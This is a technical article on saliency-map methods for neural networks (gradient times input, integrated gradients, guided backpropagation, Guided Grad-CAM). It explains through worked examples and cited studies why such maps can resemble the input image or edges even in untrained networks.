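|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Grey (0.5) | 2 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| White (1) | 4 | 0 | 4 |

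Each row correctly adds up to the difference between the image's score and the reference's score. But someone who saw only the first row would conclude that the network's output depends on the sky and not on the bird.

Gradient times input has no explicit reference but behaves as if its reference were zero, and the shade that zero represents depends on how the pixels are encoded. Many networks receive pixel values between −1 and 1, so zero is mid-grey and black is −1. If we rescale the example this way and adjust the weights to keep the scores the same, gradient times input gives 2 for the bird and 0.5 for the sky, as in the grey row. The absolute values in such a map show how far each pixel is from mid-grey, so black and white areas both stand out.

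Ancona and colleagues encoded their MNIST digits from −1 to 1, and in one of their maps integrated gradients gave high scores to the empty centre of a handwritten zero. With black encoded as 0 and a reference of zeros, those pixels would have scored zero. The encoding also affects experiments on real networks. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) found in *Feature salience* that several methods that multiply by the image gave bright watermarks less importance when brighter pixels had smaller values.

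Researchers still often leave open how much the choice of reference affects integrated gradients. *AGOP as Explanation* (2026), which compares several attribution methods, uses a zero reference as "standard practice" and leaves sensitivity to that choice for future work.

### The case for multiplying

Multiplying by the image has a better justification than making the maps sharper. Ancona and colleagues explain it with two investments that determine a person's capital in ten years, $C=1.05\,x_1+10\,x_2$. The gradient is (1.05, 10), so the next dollar should go into the second investment. If the person has invested \$100,000 in the first and \$1,000 in the second, multiplying each amount by its gradient shows where the final \$115,000 came from: \$105,000 from the first and \$10,000 from the second. (The paper prints \$1,000 for the second, which doesn't fit its own total.) They call the gradient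 a local attribution and the product a global one, and they consider the global one usually more suitable for an explanation. But they also say it is unclear how much of the sharpness of these maps comes from the sharpness of the image.

The heatmap of a random linear model resembles the photograph, and in one sense this is correct. With random weights, bright pixels contribute more on average than dark ones, positively or negatively, to the difference between the model's output for the photograph and its output for a black image. But the shape of a bird in the map is not evidence that the network has learned to recognise birds.

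In an earlier workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reported that random and trained networks produce similar explanations. Sundararajan and Taly (2018) defended integrated gradients in *A Note about*. They attributed the similarity to two choices in the analysis: taking absolute values and counting pixels whose attributions are always zero because they match the black reference.

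The second choice has a large effect on rank correlation. Nearly 80 per cent of the pixels in a typical MNIST image are black, and all of them tie for the lowest rank in both maps. In the example with 20 per cent bright pixels, where the ordinary correlation was 0.71, the rank correlation of the absolute values is 0.98, which is close to what the workshop paper found.

Sundararajan and Taly repeated the measurement on 50 MNIST images. When they kept the signs, the correlation between the original and randomized maps dropped to 0. When they took absolute values and excluded the black pixels, it dropped sharply once they randomized the output layer, then levelled off at about 0.4. They traced this remaining correlation to the multiplication by the image, because multiplying digits by random vectors, with no network involved, gave an average correlation of 0.42. Their own experiment therefore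 confirms that brightness carries over into the map, even without the pixels that are zero by construction.

Their objection to the original measurement is sound, and the later paper by Adebayo and colleagues reports correlations with and without signs. But the objection is a better reason to display signs than to multiply by the image. If pixel values are never negative, multiplying by them cannot turn a positive score negative, so the signs that distinguish a trained network from a random one are already in the model factor.

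A sign that changes with the weights can still be wrong. Ancona and colleagues set random groups of pixels to zero and compared the change in the class score with the sum of those pixels' attributions. The two often agreed well on small networks, but on Inception v3 all the gradient-based methods predicted the sign of the change poorly.

The other part of the defence is that multiplying by the image makes the attributions add up to the change in output, which is a theorem for integrated gradients. Sundararajan and Taly found that this total approached zero as they randomized the network, because the score for the original label collapsed, so the total does carry information about the model. Most displays hide this by scaling every map to the same range. Adebayo and colleagues doubt that viewers would notice such a property anyway.

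But the theorem holds for random and trained networks alike, so a correct total is no evidence that the picture reflects anything learned. The theorem also constrains only the sum, not how the method divides it among the pixels. And gradient times input doesn't always give the correct total. In the flat example from the first section, it returns 0 when the output changes by 1.

Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, separated the two factors by computing integrated gradients for an Inception network with and without the factor $x-x'$ while randomizing the layers from the top. The maps with this factor kept the structure of the image, while those without it looked random from the third step on and had about half the SSIM with the original. The signed rank correlation fell close to zero in both versions.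 They showed their main result on one image and checked the SSIM on ten, and some of the drop in SSIM may be due to noise, which lowers the score by itself. Still, the comparison changes only the image factor, so it is the most direct evidence that this factor keeps the picture recognisable.

They ran the same comparison on BERT, a language model trained to classify the sentiment of film reviews. The explanations changed after randomization whether or not they included the input factor. In a text model, this factor is a difference between vectors of numbers that represent words. These vectors have no contours for a viewer to recognise, and summing the scores within each word lets positive and negative values cancel. Multiplying by the input is therefore a problem mainly when the input is an image.

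### Taking the map apart

Kokhlikyan and colleagues recommend looking at a map with and without the multiplier. For gradient times input, the model factor is the plain gradient, and for integrated gradients it is the gradient averaged along the line. For ε-LRP and DeepLIFT, one can display the modified gradient from the table before the final multiplication. Dividing a finished map by the image factor also works, except at pixels where that factor is zero or nearly so. If the bird is clear in the product but missing from the model factor, it came from the photograph.

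The map should keep the signs of the attributions, and the trained and untrained networks should share one colour scale, with the sum of the attributions printed beside each map. Keeping only the positive scores doesn't remove the image's influence, because the expected value of the positive part is also proportional to brightness. In the 20 per cent example, two positive-only maps with independent random gradients still correlate at 0.32. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) multiplies its scores by the image, keeps the positive ones for display, filters out noise and then masks the image with the result. The maps may well reflect the network, but a viewer can't tell from the final picture because the photograph enters it twice.

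For methods with a reference image, it helps to recompute the map with black, grey and white references and record the network's score for each. If a bird is highlighted with a white reference but not with a black one, the map depends on the choice of reference as well as on the network. Some change is legitimate because each reference gives a different comparison, but a conclusion such as "the network ignores the bird" should hold for more than one of them. Any contours visible in the signed model factor, before it is multiplied by the image, were not introduced by the multiplication.

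## Edges from an untrained convolutional network

A plain gradient is not multiplied by the image, so any edges in it must have another source. The image still affects the gradient by determining which ReLUs are on. Adebayo and colleagues used a very small model to show that this alone can make a heatmap look like the output of an edge detector, even when the weights are random.

### One filter, a ReLU and a sum

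The model slides a single 3 × 3 filter over a grey image, applies a ReLU to each response and adds up the results:

$$r_{ij}=\sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{l=-1}^{1}w_{kl}\,x_{i+k,\,j+l},\qquad \ell(x)=\sum_{i,j}\max(r_{ij},0)$$

Away from the border, each pixel lies under the filter nine times, each time beneath a different weight. When the filter is centred on the pixel, the pixel meets the central weight; when the filter is centred one step to the left, it meets the right-hand weight, and so on. Each of these nine positions contributes its weight to the pixel's derivative if its ReLU is on, and nothing if it is off. With $a_{ij}=1$ for a ReLU that is on and 0 for one that is off,

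$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial x_{ij}}=\sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{l=-1}^{1}a_{i-k,\,j-l}\,w_{kl}$$

(Adebayo and colleagues have plus signs in the indices of $a$, which is correct for a convolution that mirrors the filter first.)

The image affects the right-hand side only through nine on-off values, so the gradient at a pixel can take at most $2^9=512$ different values. In an evenly lit area, the filter covers the same nine numbers wherever it is, so the ReLUs are all on or all off and the gradient is constant. It equals the sum of the weights if the ReLUs are on and zero if they are off. At a contour, the filter covers two levels of brightness, which can turn some of the ReLUs on or off. The gradient then changes along the contour, and a line appears in the map.

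### A worked example in one dimension

Take a row of eight pixels that steps from 0.2 to 0.8, and the filter (1, −2, 0.5). At the fourth pixel the response is 1 × 0.2 − 2 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.2. All the other responses are negative:

| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Response | – | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.2 | −1.0 | −0.4 | −0.4 | – |
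| ReLU | – | off | off | on | off | off | off | – |
| Gradient | 0 | 0 | 1 | −2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only one unit is on, so the map contains one copy of the filter, at the step, and zeros elsewhere. Gradient times input gives 0.2, −0.4 and 0.4 at the same three pixels. These add up to 0.2, the model's output.

The map describes the model correctly. Raising the third pixel by 0.01 raises the output by 0.01, while raising the seventh by the same amount does not change it. A heatmap can therefore be faithful to the model and show an edge even though the model has learned nothing.

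The filter (1, 1, 1) gives a different result. All its responses to this row are positive, from 0.6 on the dark side to 2.4 on the bright side, so every unit is on. The gradient is 3 at pixels 3 to 6 and shows no trace of the step. (It falls to 2 and then 1 at the two ends, where fewer filter positions cover each pixel.)

### When an edge appears

Regions with an edge need not have a different activation pattern from their surroundings, as the second filter shows, although Adebayo and colleagues write that they will. In a flat area of brightness $x$, the response is $x$ times the sum of the filter's weights. If there is no bias and brightness is positive, the sign of that sum determines the state of the ReLUs in every flat area, dark or bright. An edge then shows up in the activation pattern only if the response changes sign where the filter straddles it. This can't happen with (1, 1, 1),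 because all its weights are positive.

Whether an edge shows up in the gradient also depends on its contrast. For a step from $a$ to a brighter value $b$, the filter (1, −2, 0.5) gives $0.5b-a$ at the last dark pixel, so the unit turns on only if the bright side is more than twice as bright as the dark side. A step from 0.2 to 0.35 therefore doesn't show up, while steps from 0.2 to 0.5 and from 0.2 to 0.8 give identical gradients. A Sobel filter would respond to all three steps in proportion to their size. If the three weights are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero, only about a quarter of filters switch any unit on or off at the step from 0.2 to 0.8.

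Changing how the pixels are encoded can reverse the result. If pixel values run from −1 to 1, the two brightness values become −0.6 and 0.6. The filter (1, 1, 1), which showed no edge before, is then off on the dark side and on across the bright side. The gradient rises from 0 to 3 at the step, so the saliency map shows the bright area as a filled shape.

The model also uses the same filter everywhere. If each position had its own random weights, a flat area would contain a random mix of active and inactive ReLUs, and its gradient would be noise. Finally, the model gives every unit the same weight in the total, which ordinary classifiers often don't do.

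### Whether the argument extends to deep networks

Adebayo and colleagues write only one sentence about deeper networks: "Perhaps a similar principle applies for stacked convolutional layers." Their experiments do little to support this conjecture, since the plain gradient of a deep network changed markedly when they randomized the weights. This change does not refute the conjecture, because two maps can differ greatly and both contain edges.

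Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) provide more direct evidence in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*. They analysed an untrained network with one convolutional layer followed by a fully connected layer, so each filter has a separate random output weight at every position. They proved that the network's plain gradient approaches Gaussian noise as the number of filters grows, and argued that extra layers barely change this. They also tested a photograph of a tabby cat, and the plain gradient was noise for both a 256-filter version of this network and an untrained VGG-16.

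The two results differ because of the output weights. In a flat area of positive brightness, about half of all random filters have a positive sum, so they are on throughout the area. Each of them adds a constant to the gradient in the summing model, but adds speckle when the output weights are random. About half the filters are also on at an edge, so the speckle is no stronger there, and taking absolute values doesn't reveal the contour.

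The summing model also can't explain why guided backpropagation and the plain gradient produce different maps in deep networks. In the untrained VGG-16, the guided backpropagation map showed the cat, but the plain gradient map did not. In the summing model, the gradient that arrives at each ReLU is exactly 1, so guided backpropagation has no negative values to discard and the two maps are identical.

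Some architectures are closer to the summing model. ResNet-50, for example, averages each of its last feature maps over all positions before the final layer, so all positions in a map share one output weight. In a one-layer network built this way, the gradient is constant across flat areas even if the output weights are random, and edges can appear. The theorem by Nie and colleagues doesn't cover this case. Inception networks also average their last feature maps. But when Kokhlikyan and colleagues randomized one, its gradients averaged along the line to the reference looked random from the third step on. In the one-layer model, a plain gradient can show edges without training, but the evidence suggests that deep untrained networks mostly produce noise.

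### Architecture as a prior

A prior here is a preference for some patterns over others that exists before any training. In their earlier workshop paper, Adebayo and colleagues suggested that low-level features dominate explanations of single predictions, and that the architecture strongly shapes these features even when the weights are random. This hypothesis was about heatmaps, whereas the research on random networks cited in their later paper is about recognising and restoring images.

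Saxe, Koh and colleagues (2011), in *On Random Weights and Unsupervised Feature Learning*, asked why networks with random filters sometimes recognise objects almost as well as trained ones. They studied a unit that applies one filter at every position in a small window, squares the responses and adds them. Among all inputs of the same overall strength, the one that excites this unit most is a pattern of regular stripes at the frequency to which the filter responds most strongly. The stripes can be shifted sideways without changing the result. This holds for random filters as well as trained ones. (The proof lets the filter wrap around the edges of the window, and a second theorem shows that stripes are nearly optimal without this.)

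Because the filter's output is squared, an input with a single frequency produces the largest response. Suppose a filter amplifies one stripe pattern by 3 and another by 2. An input of strength 1 made entirely of the first pattern gives a response of 3² = 9, while an input of the same strength with its energy split equally between the two gives (9 + 4)/2 = 6.5.

The two filters in the worked example differ in the same respect. The filter (1, −2, 0.5) gives a response of size 3.5 to pixels that alternate between 1 and −1, but only 0.5 to a constant row of ones. The filter (1, 1, 1) gives responses of size 1 and 3 to the same two inputs, so it responds best to uniform brightness. Saxe and colleagues treat that case separately because the best input then has no stripes.

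Random features can be very useful for classification, even when only the final classifier is trained on labels. On NORB, a collection of photographs of objects in varying poses and lighting, a network with random filters reached an accuracy of 95.2 per cent, against 94.4 per cent for an earlier trained convolutional network. On a greyscale version of CIFAR-10, the best random network reached 53.2 per cent and the best trained one 59.5, while a linear classifier on the pixels reached 28.2. Giving each position its own random filter lowered accuracy by an average of 3.8 percentage points on a reduced greyscale version of NORB and 1.5 on CIFAR-10, so sharing filters across positions explains only part of the random networks' success.

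Saxe and colleagues recommended separately reporting how well a network performs with random weights, to distinguish what the architecture contributes from what learning adds. Comparing a trained network's heatmap with an untrained network's follows the same logic.

The second line of research concerns networks that produce images. Ulyanov, Vedaldi and Lempitsky (2017), in *Deep Image Prior*, restored damaged photographs with a network that had never seen another image. The network starts with random weights $\theta$ and receives a random input $z$. An optimiser then adjusts the weights until the output fits the damaged photograph $x_0$:

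$$\theta^*=\arg\min_\theta E\big(f_\theta(z),x_0\big),\qquad \text{restored image}=f_{\theta^*}(z)$$

The error $E$ depends on the task. To fill in missing areas, for example, it can be computed from only the surviving pixels, and the network supplies the rest. According to *A Bayesian Perspective on the Deep Image Prior* (2019), this works because suitable convolutional networks tend to produce smooth outputs from random inputs. The paper also notes a large risk of overfitting when a network is fitted to one image. For enlarging small images, *Deep Learning for Image Super-resolution* (2019) reports that the method is about 1 dB better than bicubic interpolation, a standard formula for enlarging images, and about 2 dB worse than networks trained on many examples.

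Both results show that an architecture can favour the structure of natural images before it has been trained on any, but neither involves a heatmap. Deep Image Prior also adjusts the weights to fit the photograph, so the network is no longer random by the time it produces a convincing picture.

### Finding objects with random weights

Cao and Wu (2021), in *A Random CNN Sees Objects*, come closer to heatmaps. They passed photographs through an untrained ResNet-50 and added up the 2,048 feature maps before the final averaging, which gave a 7 × 7 grid of total activation. They then marked the cells above the grid's mean as the object. The map needs neither a gradient nor a class. They counted a predicted box as correct if its overlap with the true box was at least half of the area the two covered together. The percentages of correct boxes on ImageNet and on CUB-200, a collection of bird photographs,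 were:

| | ImageNet | CUB-200 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, trained | 51.9 | 44.8 |
| ResNet-50, untrained | 48.2 | 41.8 |
| VGG-16, untrained | 40.8 | 33.5 |
| ViT-Base, trained | 50.9 | 48.6 |
| ViT-Base, untrained | 40.5 | 31.9 |
| Box around the whole image | 38.8 | 19.1 |

On ImageNet, the trained ResNet-50 beats the whole-image box by 13.1 points, and the untrained one beats it by 9.4. Training therefore added only 3.7 points, so judging by the trained network's score alone would greatly overstate its contribution.

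Cao and Wu suspect that backgrounds have less texture than objects, and that ReLUs are more likely to switch off in areas with little texture. Replacing the ReLUs with sigmoids lowered the score on birds from 41.8 to 22.6, and removing layers also lowered it. But softplus, a smooth relative of the ReLU that never reaches zero, raised the score to 51.6, so the effect doesn't require units that switch off completely. The explanation also has a theoretical difficulty. In a plain network with random weights centred on zero and no biases, a unit is equally likely to be on at a flat patch and at a textured one, so any contrast would have to come from how strongly the active units respond. Photographers tend to put their subject in the middle, so a fixed central box would be a useful additional baseline.

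ViT-Base is a vision transformer, which divides the image into patches and relates them to one another instead of passing the image through many layers of sliding filters. Cao and Wu concluded from its larger gap between trained and untrained scores that the ability to find objects is specific to convolutional networks. However, the untrained VGG-16, which is convolutional, does about as well as the untrained transformer, and both score well above the whole-image box on birds. Depth and other design choices seem to matter at least as much as convolution.

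The untrained network lost its advantage when the map had to relate to a class. Class activation mapping (CAM), a forerunner of Grad-CAM, weights each feature map by its contribution to one class. On ImageNet, CAM scored 52.9 per cent with trained weights and 33.8 per cent with random weights, which was lower than the score for a box covering the whole image.

### Uses for a map of the architecture

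Adebayo and colleagues accept that an explanation independent of the learned weights can still provide information about the architecture. They would use it only for tasks where knowing the architecture is enough. A doctor who wants a diagnosis explained wants to know what the network learned from earlier scans, so an explanation of this kind would not be enough.

An untrained network's saliency map can be enough for finding an object to crop or cut out, because the map only has to mark the object roughly and need not reflect anything a network has learned. Cao and Wu used such maps to keep the likely object in each photograph and replace its background with patches from another photograph. They then pretrained a second network on the altered images without labels. With 10,000 pretraining images, the replacement raised a strict accuracy score for object detection from 45.9 to 48.5. Choosing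 the patches at random raised it to 47.4, so the maps added 1.1 points.

### Dead salmons

The problem extends beyond heatmaps. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures, because the researchers had deliberately not corrected for making many comparisons at once. The paper uses "dead salmon" for any case in which a full analysis returns an explanation for a system known to lack the relevant mechanism. It cites examples from saliency maps and from attempts to find meaningful features inside language models or to identify the parts of a network that carry out a task.

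The paper's own experiments are on language models. In one, a probe (a simple classifier trained on a network's internal activations) classified film reviews as positive or negative. The probe did far better than guessing at every layer of a trained BERT, but its accuracy was not significantly different at any layer from that of probes on 100 randomly reinitialized copies of the network. In a second experiment, the probe identified parts of speech, and only the middle layers of the trained network did significantly better than the random copies.

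According to the paper, the second experiment turned out as it did because much of the information is already in the input and survives a pass through random layers. This is the input-structure confound in text. Comparing the probe with guessing does not separate what the network computed from what the words already contained.

The proposed remedy is to run the same analysis on $B$ randomized networks and count how many of them score at least as high as the real one:

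$$\hat p=\frac{1+\#\{b: T_b\ge T_{\text{trained}}\}}{B+1}$$

For a heatmap of the bird, $T$ could be the share of the total score that falls inside the bird's outline. Suppose this share is 62 per cent for the trained network and at least as high for 2 of 20 untrained networks. Then $\hat p=3/21\approx0.14$, which is weak evidence that training caused the score to concentrate on the bird. If no untrained network reached 62 per cent, $\hat p$ would be $1/21\approx0.048$.

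The choice of $T$ is crucial. For attribution methods, the paper suggests using the correlation between a map's scores and the measured effects of changing the input. But a method that is faithful to every network would score equally well on random and trained ones. In a linear model, gradient times input gives the exact effect of setting each pixel to zero, whatever the weights are, so every $T$ is 1 and so is $\hat p$. A high $\hat p$ would then be no reason to distrust the map. The test can show whether a score depends on training, but not whether the map is faithful.

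The result also depends on how the untrained network's random weights are drawn. Cao and Wu normally used the Kaiming scheme for ResNet-50. When they switched to the Xavier scheme, a standard method for setting initial weights, the score on birds fell from 41.8 to 32.6 per cent. A trained network would look considerably better against the lower score, so it should be compared with an untrained network that uses the same scheme its own training started from.

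## Guided backpropagation as reconstruction of the image

In an untrained VGG-16, guided backpropagation produced a picture of the cat in the photograph, while the plain gradient produced noise. The two methods differ only in how they handle negative gradients at a ReLU, so that difference must account for the picture. Guided backpropagation's handling of these gradients also removes most of the information about the class. As a result, some of the sharpest maps in common use provide very little evidence about why a network chose one label over another.

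### Changing the unit barely changes the map

In *Salient deconvolutional networks* (2016), Mahendran and Vedaldi compared three ways of sending a signal backwards through a network: the plain gradient, guided backpropagation, and DeconvNet, which Zeiler and Fergus had introduced to picture what activates a neuron. Simonyan and colleagues had already shown that DeconvNet matches ordinary backpropagation except at the ReLUs, where it passes on every positive gradient, even if the unit was off.

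A backward pass starts from the unit to be explained. It also uses a record of which ReLUs were on in the forward pass and which position held the largest value in each max-pooling window. (Max pooling shrinks a feature map by keeping only that value from each small window.) Mahendran and Vedaldi kept this record fixed in AlexNet, an early ImageNet network, and changed only the unit. They tried the most active unit, another picked at random, and a random positive mixture of all units. The resulting pictures barely differed, particularly for deep layers. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both highlighted whatever foreground object the network had responded to, regardless of the class they were supposed to explain.

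A network's pooling positions and ReLU states hold a lot of information about the input image. Mahendran and Vedaldi trained networks to reconstruct an image from another network's output, with pooling positions, ReLU states or both as extra input. Using both gave an error 46 per cent lower than using ReLU states alone, and 15 per cent lower than using pooling positions alone.

They also tested eight variants of the backward pass on a picture of a trilobite. The trilobite's edges appeared only in the variants that discarded negative gradients. Using the ReLU states made the edges sharper, and using the pooling positions helped slightly.

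### Why random filters add up to the image

Nie and colleagues explained this mathematically for an untrained network. The simplest version has one hidden layer of $N$ filters, each covering the whole image $x$:

$$S(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{N}v_i\max(w_i\cdot x,0)$$

All the filter weights and output weights $v_i$ are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $c$. The two maps are

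$$\text{plain: }\sum_i v_i\,\mathbf 1[w_i\cdot x>0]\,w_i\qquad\text{guided: }\sum_i\max(v_i,0)\,\mathbf 1[w_i\cdot x>0]\,w_i$$

Both are weighted sums of the filters that are on. Split each filter into a part along the image and a part at right angles to it:

$$w=t\,\frac{x}{\|x\|}+w_\perp$$

The filter is on exactly when $t>0$. This condition says nothing about $w_\perp$, which is as likely to point one way as the other and averages out to zero. The part along the image can't average out, because the ReLU has removed every negative $t$. Counting the filters that are off as zeros,

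$$E\big[w\,\mathbf 1[w\cdot x>0]\big]=\frac{x}{\|x\|}\int_0^\infty\frac{t}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,c}\,e^{-t^2/2c^2}\,dt=\frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\frac{x}{\|x\|}\approx0.40\,c\,\frac{x}{\|x\|}$$

Half the filters are off, so the average over only the active ones is twice as large, about $0.80\,c$. Either way, the average of the active filters is a faint copy of the image.

In the plain gradient, about half the output weights $v_i$ are negative and turn their copies of the image into negatives. The average of $v_i$ is zero, so the copies cancel and leave noise. Guided backpropagation drops the negative weights. The average of $\max(v_i,0)$ is also $0.40\,c$, so the remaining copies add up to about $0.16\,Nc^2\,x/\|x\|$.

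A guided backpropagation map depends on the class only through that class's output weights, and the average of the positive parts of those weights is the same for every class. With enough filters, the maps for "cat" and "dog" are therefore the same.

Zheng and colleagues later showed that the weights needn't follow a normal distribution, as long as they favour no direction. They also extended the result to other methods that filter out negative terms, including some versions of LRP. Sixt and colleagues separately proved, using products of non-negative matrices, that some of those methods lose the influence of later layers.

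### Local patches and patch brightness

The number of filters needed depends on how many pixels each one covers. If a filter covers $p$ numbers, the leftover noise in the guided map has a length of about $c^2\sqrt{Np}/2$, so

$$\frac{\text{image}}{\text{noise}}\approx\frac1\pi\sqrt{\frac Np}$$

Nie and colleagues tried a fully connected network with 4,096 hidden units on a 224 × 224 colour photograph (150,528 values). The formula gives an image-to-noise ratio of about 0.05, and their guided backpropagation map was noise, as predicted. The network would need about 1.5 million hidden units for the image to be as strong as the noise.

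A convolutional filter covers only a small patch of the image. The convolutional network had 256 filters of 7 × 7 pixels and three colours, or 147 numbers each, which gives a ratio of 0.42 for one patch. The filters moved in steps of two pixels, so about 12 patches covered each pixel. If the noise in these patches is roughly independent, adding them up raises the ratio to about 1.5. This network's guided map showed the cat. In another comparison, a fully connected network with 70,000 hidden units did worse than a convolutional one with 64 filters, even though the fully connected network worked on a smaller version of the photograph.

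Using patches also changes what the method recovers. Each patch $y$ contributes $y/\|y\|$, the patch divided by its length, and the map adds these contributions where patches overlap. Nie and colleagues conclude that the result is approximately the image by assuming that all patches have the same length. Photographs don't satisfy this assumption, since a dark patch has a smaller length than a bright one.

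The effect is easy to see in the row of pixels that steps from 0.2 to 0.8. Suppose that the row continues in both directions and that filters cover three pixels each. A flat patch becomes (0.58, 0.58, 0.58) after the division, whatever its brightness. The patch (0.2, 0.2, 0.8) becomes (0.24, 0.24, 0.94). Adding the three patches over each pixel gives, up to a constant factor:

| Brightness | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
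|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovered | 1.73 | 1.73 | 1.39 | 0.99 | 2.22 | 1.85 | 1.73 | 1.73 |

The dark and bright areas have the same value, and only the step between them has a different one. With many filters, an untrained one-layer network would therefore produce something closer to an edge map than to the photograph.

Deeper networks can restore the brightness. If the signal that arrives at each filter is proportional to the filter's activation, the activation cancels the division:

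$$E\big[\max(w\cdot y,0)\,w\big]=\frac{c^2}{2}\,y$$

Nie and colleagues treat the backpropagated signal as independent of the activations also in deep networks. Zheng and colleagues argue that the signal becomes aligned with the activations as it moves down through the layers, which improves the reconstruction. In VGG-16, the map resembled the input more closely as Zheng and colleagues applied the guided rule to more layers. When they sent a middle layer's activations back in place of the usual signal, they recovered nearly the whole photograph.

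### What max pooling adds

DeconvNet also discards negative gradients, but it doesn't check whether a filter was on. It averages over all filters, and that average is zero. Nie and colleagues accordingly found only noise when they applied it to their small untrained network. Adding a max-pooling layer made the cat appear:

| Method | Passes the gradient if | Untrained, no pooling | Untrained, max pooling |
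|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | the unit was on | noise | noise |
| DeconvNet | the gradient is positive | noise | image |
| Guided backpropagation | both | image | image |

The backward pass through max pooling sends the gradient only to the unit with the largest value in each window. That unit is off only if every unit in the window is off. With four independent units, each off half the time, all four are off in one window out of 16. (Neighbouring units cover overlapping patches, so the real figure is higher.) Pooling therefore sends most of the gradient to active units, as the missing check would. Nie and colleagues suspect that the gradient that still reaches inactive units causes the odd textures in DeconvNet maps.

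### What training changes

The theorem covers only random weights. After training, the filters no longer point in all directions, and some patches activate none of them. Nie and colleagues call these parts of the patch space "dead zones". Filters in the first layer usually respond to edges, so that layer removes flat patches. Later layers remove more of the background, which leaves a partial reconstruction of the image.

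They compared guided maps with the output of a simple edge detector that subtracts from each pixel the value of its left-hand neighbour. The two looked very similar at first glance, but guided backpropagation left out some of the background. Zheng and colleagues found the same with a photograph of a bird. The guided map from an untrained VGG-16 reproduced the scene, while the map from a trained one left out the leaves and branches and kept the bird's edges. So a trained network's guided map does contain some evidence about the model, because it shows which parts of the image the convolutional layers suppress.

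Nie and colleagues used VGG-16 to find out which layers produce this reconstruction. When they kept the trained weights up to the first convolution of the fifth block and randomized everything above it, the map was almost the same as the fully trained network's. They also randomized single layers. Randomizing the first convolutional layer blurred the map. Randomizing one in the third block left the map sharp but brought back much of the background, and randomizing one in the fifth block left it clean. The fine detail evidently comes from early layers, far from where the network computes its class scores.

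The paper attributes guided backpropagation's insensitivity to class to the first fully connected layer of VGG-16. The weights into two randomly chosen units in this layer had nearly identical histograms, and the paper concludes that every unit in the layer has almost the same guided map. That doesn't follow, because a histogram shows how large the weights are but not which inputs they belong to.

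Their measurements are more convincing. For each of 10,000 ImageNet images, they computed maps for two random classes and measured the distance between the two maps. The distance was much larger for the plain gradient than for guided backpropagation or DeconvNet, in both a trained and an untrained VGG-16. They also altered a photograph of a panda very slightly so that the trained network classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The plain gradient map changed considerably, but the guided map stayed almost the same.

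The result for the plain gradient seems to contradict Mahendran and Vedaldi, who found that it also depended little on the chosen unit, but the two studies used different measures. Mahendran and Vedaldi judged pictures by eye, and the bright region of a gradient map can stay in place while the speckle inside it changes completely. A pixel-by-pixel distance includes all of that change. The large distance in the untrained network, which has learned nothing about any class, shows that a map can change with the class without showing where that class appears in the image.

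Training affects what a guided backpropagation map leaves out of the image, but what remains is nearly the same for every class, so the map can't explain why the network chose one class over another. This evidence supports a position between that of Nie and colleagues, who conclude that guided backpropagation is in principle unrelated to the network's decisions, and that of Zheng and colleagues, who say it shows the input information behind a decision. This may not hold for every network and task, since guided backpropagation passes randomization tests on some redesigned tasks. But in 2026, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* still used it as the example of a modified backward rule that fails such tests.

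### The bone-age radiograph

Reconstruction helps explain why Adebayo and colleagues could not tell a trained network's guided backpropagation map of a bone X-ray from a random network's. The X-ray came from a Radiological Society of North America challenge.

The theory predicts that the random network's map will show the bones, because they are in the image, but not that the trained network's map will look the same, since training normally removes some of the background. The two maps probably look alike because a radiograph has little background to remove. The bones are already the main structure against a dark surround, so a partial reconstruction would look much like a full one.

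Adebayo and colleagues show only one radiograph, so the example can't tell us how often this happens.

### How Guided Grad-CAM inherits the detail

The fine lines in Guided Grad-CAM come from guided backpropagation, because the Grad-CAM map it is multiplied by is too coarse to contain any. For a 224 × 224 pixel photograph, each cell of the 14 × 14 Grad-CAM grid covers 16 × 16 pixels. After smooth enlargement, neighbouring pixels have almost the same value.

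Suppose guided backpropagation gives 0.9 to a pixel on one of a cat's stripes and 0.1 to the pixel beside it. If Grad-CAM gives both pixels 0.8 for "cat", multiplying the two maps gives 0.72 and 0.08. If Grad-CAM gives both pixels 0.1 for "dog", the products are 0.09 and 0.01. The stripe pixel is nine times as bright as its neighbour in both products, so changing the class from "cat" to "dog" dims the area but leaves its pattern the same.

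Selvaraju and colleagues point out that their map for "tiger cat" highlights the stripes, which they call important for predicting that kind of cat. The network may well use the stripes, but the map can't show that it does. The map's Grad-CAM factor is evidence that the network relied on the region around the cat, but the stripes come from guided backpropagation, which also highlights them when the target class is the dog.

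This also explains why Grad-CAM passed the weight randomization test and Guided Grad-CAM failed. Randomizing the weights changes which regions of the Guided Grad-CAM map are bright, but the lines inside those regions come from the guided backpropagation map, which hardly changes.

### Checking whether the fine detail moves

One way to test whether the lines in a sharp heatmap are meaningful is to change the target class. A photograph with two objects works best, because a useful map should change obviously when the target switches from one object to the other. Sixt and colleagues use a version that works for any photograph, measuring the SSIM between the map for the correct class and the map for a random class.

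The other half of the check is to randomize the top layers, starting with the one that produces the class scores, and recompute the map. Deleting weights is not a substitute, because severe damage to those layers can change a map even if it doesn't depend on what they have learned. Zheng and colleagues found that setting most of the weights in the top layers to zero removed much of the content of guided maps, while randomizing the same layers barely changed the maps.

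With Guided Grad-CAM, it is best to run both checks on the guided backpropagation map before it is multiplied by the Grad-CAM map. In the product, a change in regional shading could hide the fact that the lines have stayed the same. If only the product is available, subtracting a blurred copy from each map removes most of the shading and leaves the lines.

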